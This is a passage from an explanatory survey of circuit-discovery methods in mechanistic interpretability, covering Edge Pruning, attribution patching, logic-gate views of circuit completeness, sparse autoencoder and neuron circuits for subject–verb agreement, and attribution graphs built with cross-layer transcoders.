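Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on many tasks more so. On some tasks, circuits chosen by actually patching each edge were better than both. Two circuits could overlap equally with a reference circuit yet differ in faithfulness, so they argued that faithfulness should be tested directly rather than inferred from overlap. Work on improving the approximation continues, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also uses the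 rate at which the gradient changes.

### Edge Pruning: learning all the choices together

EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, and ACDC commits to one edge before it looks at the next. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead optimized the choice of all edges at once. They gave the edge from node j to node i a mask value z(j,i) between 0 and 1, so that node i receives

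Σⱼ [z(j,i) · y(j) + (1 − z(j,i)) · y′(j)]

where y(j) is node j's current output and y′(j) is its output on the other sentence. At z = 1 the edge works normally, at z = 0 it is ablated, and at z = 0.3 it carries 30% of the current value and 70% of the replacement.

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks. The training objective combines KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that pushes the number of edges towards a target. After training, the algorithm rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone, so they added masks for whole nodes, which can remove many edges at once.

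The method needs a lot of memory. Normally all nodes in a layer read the same residual stream, but with masks each node receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store each output separately.

On the indirect-object task with varied sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits that kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
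|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning took about as long with 100,000 examples as with fewer, because the researchers fixed the number of training steps. With 100,000 examples, the outputs of the ACDC and EAP circuits were further from the model's than a random choice between the two names, which would score 0.69. On simpler tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she", the differences were smaller. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

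The largest model tested was CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges at this level of detail. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% of the answers right, against 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25% right, against 89.25% for the full model. Both circuits have less than 0.04% of the model's edges.

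The accuracy of these circuits overstates how closely they match the model. Each gave the same answer as the full model only about 90% of the time, so each got some expressions right that the model got wrong, and vice versa. The two circuits shared 653 edges, and those edges alone gave 72.5% accuracy with instructions and 68.25% with examples. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Finding the circuits took 32 high-end GPUs, and the researchers interpreted only a small region of the circuits.

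### Combining attribution with pruning

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, used EAP to discard the least promising edges and then ran Edge Pruning on the rest. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with about 6% of the edges kept, this took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The two circuits were about equally faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for Edge Pruning, and logit differences of 3.42 and 3.48. EAP alone took 4 seconds and reached a logit difference of 3.13.

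The order of the two steps matters for the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads act together with other heads, and EAP gives them low individual scores. When Gu and colleagues used EAP alone to find a small circuit, they lost some of these heads. When they used EAP as a first step with a generous cutoff, all four survived, and Edge Pruning then kept them. The researchers tested only this task and model, and they had not tuned the cutoff. Any head that scored below it would be removed before the more careful Edge Pruning step.

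### Scoring circuits across sizes

Comparing methods at a single circuit size can be misleading, since one may be better at 100 edges and another at 1,000. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares them across a range of sizes. Researchers submit either several circuits or an importance score for every component, which the benchmark can use to build circuits of any size. It then calculates the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method that reaches high faithfulness with few edges has a larger area than one that needs many.

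In the benchmark's first results, attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same scoring. Two strategies were particularly effective. One was to combine several methods into an ensemble, which one entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), explored in detail. The other was to filter out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Both strategies make the ranking less dependent on one noisy set of scores.

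However, the area still measures faithfulness, so finding a second mechanism that does the same job as the first does not raise it.

### Redundant inputs: AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats parts of a circuit as logic gates to explain how search algorithms miss such mechanisms. In its smallest example, two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, send values to a node B, which computes a function of their sum x. Each head outputs 0 when ablated and 1 when active, except in the ADDER gate, where A₂ outputs 1.5 when active.

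| Gate | B's output | Both active | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Researchers can test the edges into B by noising, where they start with both heads active and ablate one, or by denoising, where they start with both ablated and restore one. ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning normally use noising.

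Noising reveals both inputs to the AND gate, because ablating either one changes the output from 1 to 0. With the OR gate, ablating either head alone changes nothing, so ACDC drops the first edge it tests. It then keeps the second edge, which is now the only support for B. Which head appears in the circuit therefore depends on the order of testing. EAP finds neither edge, because the output is flat at x = 2 and both gradients are 0. Edge Pruning keeps one edge, because matching the model's output requires one, and the size penalty removes the other. The masks' starting values determine which one it keeps.

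Denoising reverses the pattern. Restoring either input to the OR gate changes its output from 0 to 1, but restoring only one input to the AND gate leaves its output at 0.

| Method | OR, noising | AND, noising | OR, denoising | AND, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One input | Both | Both | One input |
| EAP | Neither | Both | Both | Neither |
| Edge Pruning | One input | Both | Both | One input |

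All three methods find both inputs to the ADDER gate in either direction. Chen, Yang and colleagues did not test EAP-IG. If both inputs to the OR gate rose together from 0 to 1 along the blend, the gate's average gradient over five steps would be 0.4 in size, so EAP-IG would score each edge 0.4 and detect both.

Suppose ACDC has kept only the edge from A₂ to the OR gate. Ablating A₁ leaves B's output at 1, the same as in the full model, and ablating both heads changes it to 0, so faithfulness is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, a perfect score. Ablating the circuit instead leaves A₁ active, so B still outputs 1 and the completeness score is also 1, when the ideal is 0. Someone who relied on this circuit would wrongly predict that ablating A₂ stops the behaviour.

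The smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. An algorithm that looks for this circuit will therefore discard redundant mechanisms even if it works perfectly. A circuit whose removal makes the behaviour fail needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues proposed running both noising and denoising tests and combining the results. An edge that matters only in noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only in denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both belongs to an ADDER gate. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising circuits with the same number of edges, so the combined circuits were more complete. Faithfulness stayed about the same overall, though it improved for EAP.

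In the indirect-object circuit, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that an induction head needed input from. These labels depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits the same size. The gates are also an approximation, because real heads rarely switch cleanly between 0 and 1.

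### What it means for a circuit to be minimal

Even if faithfulness is the only requirement, an algorithm can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguished four standards of minimality, and illustrated them with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
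- v₆ = 0

The network combines all six components with XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for every input.

| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
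| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because v₆ does nothing. (The example that Hadad and colleagues give for quasi-minimality, v₁ to v₅, also meets the stricter local standard.) In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves the right answer. The pair v₂, v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither component can be removed from the pair, but v₁ computes the same result by itself.

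Stronger standards require more faithfulness tests. For n components, a binary search reaches a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests. Repeated passes that try to remove each component reach a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² tests. One pass is enough for a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary tests are not monotonic. For example, Wang's 13-head circuit would pass a test requiring 90% of the model's logit difference, but the 26-head circuit, at 87%, would fail.

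Hadad and colleagues built a test that is monotonic under certain conditions. A circuit passes only if its output stays within a set distance of the model's for every input in a small region around chosen examples, and for every replacement value that a specified range of inputs could produce. Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish this, because the regions contain infinitely many points. Instead, they joined the model and the circuit into one larger network and used a verification program to prove a limit on the difference between the two outputs.

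Hadad and colleagues tested four image-processing networks with between 8 and 72 components, each a neuron or an image filter. Circuits from an ordinary sampling-based search stayed within the limit throughout the input region in 46.5% of cases for the largest network and 9.5% for the smallest. The verified circuits all did, by construction, and were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 in the largest network. But the average search in that network took 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. The proofs also cover only slight changes to a few images at a time. The network for recognizing handwritten digits has 10,479 parameters, compared with about 117 million in GPT-2 small, and the researchers acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

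Finding the smallest circuit is hard for a more basic reason. A network with 72 components has 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21, possible circuits, and there is no known shortcut that works in every case. Suppose a network computes

(A₁ OR A₂) AND (A₂ OR A₃)

with all three inputs normally active. A₂ alone is enough to keep the output at 1. But a search that tests A₂ first will drop it, since A₁ and A₃ cover for it, and must then keep both of those. The result is subset-minimal and twice as large as necessary.

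Finding the smallest circuit here means choosing the fewest inputs that include at least one from each bracket. This is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved it quickly in every case could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Any hitting set problem can be turned into a network like this one, with an OR gate for each set and an AND gate to join them, so an algorithm that always found the smallest circuit quickly would also solve every hitting set problem quickly. Hadad and colleagues took the idea of quasi-minimality and its fast search from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who analysed circuit discovery using complexity theory in 2025.

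Finding the smallest faithful circuit is hard in general, but some cases are manageable. Hadad and colleagues proved that, under a monotonic test, this circuit is a minimum hitting set of the "blocking sets", the groups of components whose removal breaks the model's behaviour. They listed the blocking sets of up to three components in the digit network and solved the hitting set problem for those. No faithful circuit can be smaller than the solution, and in some runs the simple one-pass search had already found a circuit of that size.

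## Subject–verb agreement: circuits built from learned features and from neurons

The searches described so far start from a fixed list of components, usually heads and MLPs. Changing that list can change the resulting circuit's size by a factor of a hundred. Subject–verb agreement illustrates this well because several groups have traced it using different units. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. To do this, it has to detect that "athlete" is singular, carry that information past the clause in between, and use it to choose the verb.

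*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes and found agreement circuits in five models. These circuits kept 89.5–93.8% of the full model's accuracy on average. Marks and colleagues wanted smaller nodes that a person could label.

### Sparse autoencoders and their error terms

Marks and colleagues used features as nodes and found them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a few active features:

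x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant vector. The last term, ε(x), is the reconstruction error, the part the features don't capture. Training penalizes this error. It also penalizes the features' total activity, which keeps most features inactive on any given input.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for the embeddings and for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, with 64 features per dimension. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger Google model, they used existing autoencoders with eight features per dimension. In Pythia, the autoencoders' reconstruction errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations. Leaving these errors out would have changed what the model computes, so Marks and colleagues made each error vector its own node. With the errors included,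 the rewritten graph gives exactly the original model's output.

They then found a circuit in four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and on a copy whose subject has the other number ("athletes" for "athlete"). Store all features and errors at each token position.
2. Use integrated gradients, with ten blends of a node's two values, to estimate how much the difference in log probability between the two verb forms would change if the node took its value from the other sentence.
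3. Average the scores over many sentence pairs and keep every node whose score is larger in size than a threshold.
4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, and apply a second threshold.

One residual-stream feature can affect a later one directly or through the attention and MLP nodes between them. Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect effect from the edge score to avoid counting it twice.

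### Features, neurons and the 0.21 circuits

In Pythia-70M, a feature circuit of about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit also destroyed the model's performance on the task, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Hired raters found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

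These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to count an error node as one node, like a single neuron, because an error node is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation it belongs to. When they removed the residual-stream errors, the circuits could no longer reach high faithfulness at any size. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The scores also exclude the first third of the circuit, because nodes there tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

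The errors are also systematic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews experiments by Engels and colleagues, who could predict the squared size of an error from the original activation with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same contexts as smaller ones. Labelling a feature from its typical examples can also give a wrong idea of when it is active. The survey describes a Gemma feature that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which activates a feature specific to that word instead. Ablating the word-specific feature lowered the logit of the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters.

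Marks and colleagues studied two circuits closely, the 86-node Pythia circuit mentioned earlier and a 223-node circuit in Gemma. Both are for agreement across a relative clause, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21. The researchers chose this faithfulness by adjusting the threshold until they had a small circuit that scored just above 0.2. The average result for circuits of about 100 nodes is therefore a poor guide to the 86-node circuit, despite the similar size. Some of the nodes are errors, which the researchers could label only from their position in the graph.

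They found two pathways in each model. In one, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of a clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the phrase, where the verb comes next. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number. The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases overlapped heavily, which suggests that the models treat the two constructions similarly. This account is clear and plausible, but the nodes it is based on preserve only about a fifth of the performance.

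### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also tested whether their labels were good enough to act on. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier can do well on such data by detecting gender. In SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person inspects the features in the classifier's circuit and ablates those irrelevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

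| Pythia-70M classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the middle column. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Ablating randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. For the neuron row, they instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most involved in predicting gender, but this still worked less well than SHIFT did on features. In Gemma, SHIFT alone raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, but retraining brought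 it to 95.0%.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this test was too easy. Ablating only the ten irrelevant features found directly after the embedding, which mostly reflect individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Without autoencoders, a classifier using activations from an early layer reached 93.7% when trained on the biased biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, but the experiment can't show that circuits help to remove an unwanted concept, because deleting a short list of words works just as well.

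### A negative result on ordinary text

Most text doesn't come in pairs that differ by one word, as agreement sentences do, so Marks and colleagues adapted their method to single inputs by comparing each node with zero. They then grouped passages by the similarity of the model's internal activity and produced circuits for thousands of groups. The circuit for one group, in which the model continued numbered sequences, combined general succession features with features that recognize a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A". They left evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

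David Udell and collaborators tried the approach on GPT-2 small and reported on the forum LessWrong that it had failed. They wanted to explain individual predictions completely, including the graph's edges. They reasoned that a graph cannot explain a prediction if the last feature before the output does not account for the predicted word, whatever lies further upstream. So they looked at the single highest-scoring final feature for each of five prompts, and it matched the model's top prediction in only two. After "Copyright (C" the feature promoted closing brackets, after "To be or not to be, that is the" it promoted "question", and after "Make America Great" it promoted capitalized transition words.

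The edges did not help even in the two successful cases. Of the three upstream features most strongly connected to the bracket feature, two had no clear meaning and one seemed to represent casual exclamations. That exclamation feature was also among the top three for "question".

The test was small, with five prompts and one final feature for each, and a prediction may depend on several features together. GPT-2 also gave "question" a probability of only 6%, so the prediction being explained was weak. Udell did not measure faithfulness, so the result concerns readability. The features in the graph had plausible labels, but together they did not explain why the model produced its output. He suspected, but did not test, that the problem was training a separate autoencoder for each place in the network, and that features spanning several layers, as in cross-layer transcoder graphs, would do better.

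### Neurons inside the MLP

Arora and colleagues questioned the other half of the comparison, the circuits made of neurons. Marks and colleagues had used the word "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they studied, including MLP outputs and the residual stream. The neurons proper are inside the MLP, before the matrix that writes its result back to the stream. If hₖ is the activation of neuron k and wₖ is the vector it writes, the MLP's output is

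m = Σₖ hₖ wₖ

In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. Suppose one neuron is active only after plural subjects. A circuit built from neuron activations needs only one node to capture this signal. In the MLP's output, the signal is spread over the coordinates of wₖ, so a circuit built from output coordinates may need hundreds of nodes to capture it. Each of those nodes also carries signals from other neurons.

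A signal could be spread over many neurons, but often it isn't. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and the function turns negative numbers into zero. The result is (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation has changed the result, so the individual neurons matter to the computation, and assigning useful quantities to them during training can help. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The MLP's output has no such function acting on its coordinates. One could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the network would compute essentially the same thing. Lining up a concept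 with one output coordinate therefore has little benefit.

Arora and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but their measurements fit it. Attribution scores varied more among MLP activations than among other units and had more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for a large part of the effect. Those neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

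They ran the agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs per task to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. They found a similar difference in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Much of the apparent advantage of autoencoders had come from comparing them with MLP outputs rather than MLP activations. With integrated gradients, the scoring method Marks and colleagues had used, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP activations did.

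### RelP

A change of scoring method removed the remaining difference. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models and needs several backward passes, ten in these experiments. RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time, needs one. It calculates gradients as if the model's nonlinear steps were simple multiplications by fixed numbers:

- In the normalization step, the factor that rescales the residual stream stays fixed.
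- In attention, the attention weights stay fixed, and only the values being copied can vary.
- In the MLP's nonlinear function, x · σ(x), the factor σ(x) stays fixed (σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1).

The score of a neuron v is then

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where x and x′ are the two sentences, m is now the logit difference, and the gradient comes from the simplified model. For unpaired text, v(x′) is replaced with 0.

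Fixing these factors keeps the scores in proportion to what the model computes. For example, the function x · σ(x) equals about 1.76 at x = 2. Its true gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying that by x gives 2.18, which is more than the function's value. With σ(2) ≈ 0.88 fixed, the gradient is 0.88, and multiplying by x gives exactly the function's value, 1.76.

Llama's MLPs need one more rule because they are gated. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so with σ fixed its activation has the form h = c·x². The gradient is 2c·x, and multiplying by x gives 2h, twice the correct amount. On a pathway through ten such MLPs, the score would be 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times too large. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these multiplications, which keeps the total score constant from layer to layer. These simplifications affect only the choice of nodes, and Arora and colleagues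 tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features. RelP's advantage is less clear for larger units. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP and ordinary edge attribution patching were both 0.08 away from perfect faithfulness on average.

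The figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons. The attention heads keep working in this test, but the circuit does not explain them. There are also far more connections than neurons, so a person could read through a list of 200 neurons in an afternoon but not an account of how they interact. When Arora and colleagues tested edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get just over 80% faithfulness.

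The neurons are not always easy to label. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 has one of the highest scores at the subject, but its automatically generated description includes the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers had to read the examples that activate it most strongly to find that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English.

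### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to find a much smaller agreement circuit, in Pythia-1b. They started with 21 candidate neurons, a few of them picked using another method, and removed three that made little difference. Ten of the remaining 18 act at the subject and are much more active for plural nouns than for singular ones. An attention head in layer 13 moves this information to the last word, where some of the other eight neurons make the correct verb form more likely and others make it less likely. Nearly all of the head's effect passes through one of its 256 dimensions.

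Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right verb as a difference in log probability, which averaged 3.48. Mean-ablating the circuit lowered it to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the sentence with the opposite subject changed the preference to −2.29. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, so the swap achieved 83% of that change (5.77 / 6.96). On sentences from Wikipedia, ablation lowered the preference by 73%, and the swap achieved 82% of a complete reversal.

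The rest of the model runs normally during the swap, so the 83% shows that these components can control the verb, but not that they could determine it on their own. It is therefore not a faithfulness score. Yao and colleagues do not consider the circuit complete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number. They left out the first MLP because ablating it damages the model in general. The circuit is also specific to the finished model. Early in training, Pythia-1b was already 99% accurate on the task, but it relied on two other heads and on more neurons.

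### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Agreement requires the model to carry a single piece of information. Arora and colleagues also tried a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Anthropic's researchers had earlier traced this task in one of their own models using cross-layer transcoders, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would show the same steps.

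They attributed the model's five highest logits to individual neurons and kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. After they excluded 12 neurons that are active on every input, 257 remained. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups that had also appeared in the transcoder graph: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some labels are loose. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

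The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups, all except "state", changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, scaling this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

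The steering results are good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, and that some of its neurons do roughly what their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the mechanism. Arora and colleagues picked these neurons because their descriptions made sense, chose a separate multiplier for each group, and did not report how much of the model's performance the 23 alone would preserve. The other 234 neurons also passed the attribution threshold. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest automatic grouping and better descriptions as next steps.

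## Attribution graphs: cutting down the graph of a single prompt

The circuits described so far explain a task, and researchers find most of them by averaging over many sentences. In *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduce a method for explaining one output on one prompt. They replace a model's MLPs with features that are easier to read, draw a graph of how the features active on the prompt affect one another, and then delete most of the graph. They call the result an attribution graph. They tested the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

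### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation vector contains but not how the model computed it. To trace how one autoencoder feature affects another, researchers have to approximate the effect of the nonlinear neurons in between. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing those neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

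In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1 to ℓ

The matrix W_enc(ℓ) determines what each feature of layer ℓ responds to, and W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) determines what the features of layer ℓ′ write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the MLP's true output, summed over all layers, and penalizes feature activity.

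Ameisen and colleagues let features span layers because models often repeat the same signal in one layer after another. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to follow and have fewer places where a missing feature would break them.

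The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. With the transcoder in place of all its MLPs, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest prompts, those on which the model was over 80% confident. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token on half the prompts is a poor guide to the original, and an error in one layer also changes the input to later layers.

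### The local replacement model

To close this gap, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model, then add the transcoder's error back to the replacement as a constant at every layer and token position. Each of these constants becomes an error node, like those in Marks and colleagues' graphs. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values from the original run, as RelP does when it calculates gradients.

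The local replacement model now produces exactly the original model's output on this prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The researchers compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which fits well there but may be far off elsewhere.

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

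A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the sum over all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges, with no interaction terms. For example, if a source feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, a token contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes −0.3, the total is 1.4.

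The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward stops at them.

### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to delete, the algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges so that every node's inputs sum to 1. It stores them in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A² are then the strengths of all two-step paths, those of A³ the strengths of three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

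B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the output takes 0.7 of its input from feature 1 and 0.3 from feature 2, which takes half of its input from feature 1. The direct path from feature 1 has strength 0.7, and the path through feature 2 has strength 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Feature 1's influence on the output is therefore 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and feature 2's is 0.3.

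The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones as long as their combined share of the total stays within a limit, by default 80%. If the two features were the only nodes to rank, feature 1 would account for 0.85 / 1.15 = 74% and stay. Adding feature 2 would bring the total to 100%, so the algorithm would delete it. A similar step then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. With these settings, a graph typically keeps about a tenth of its nodes and one in 500 of its edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and changing such settings can change the explanation.

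Taking absolute values also gives influence to inputs that cancel each other out. If a node receives inputs of +5, −5 and +1, the first two each get 5/11 of the influence and the third gets only 1/11. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a feature pushed the model towards its answer.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence, so a node with some error input still gets partial credit. In the example, suppose feature 1 gets all its input from a token, and the other half of feature 2's input comes from an error node. The error node's influence is 0.15, so the replacement score is 0.85. If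 the output has a weight of 1, the completeness score is (1 + 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.85 + 0.3) = 0.93. A higher completeness score is better, unlike completeness in an ablation test.

After pruning, deleted nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report these results for an acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which should continue with "SG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
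|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
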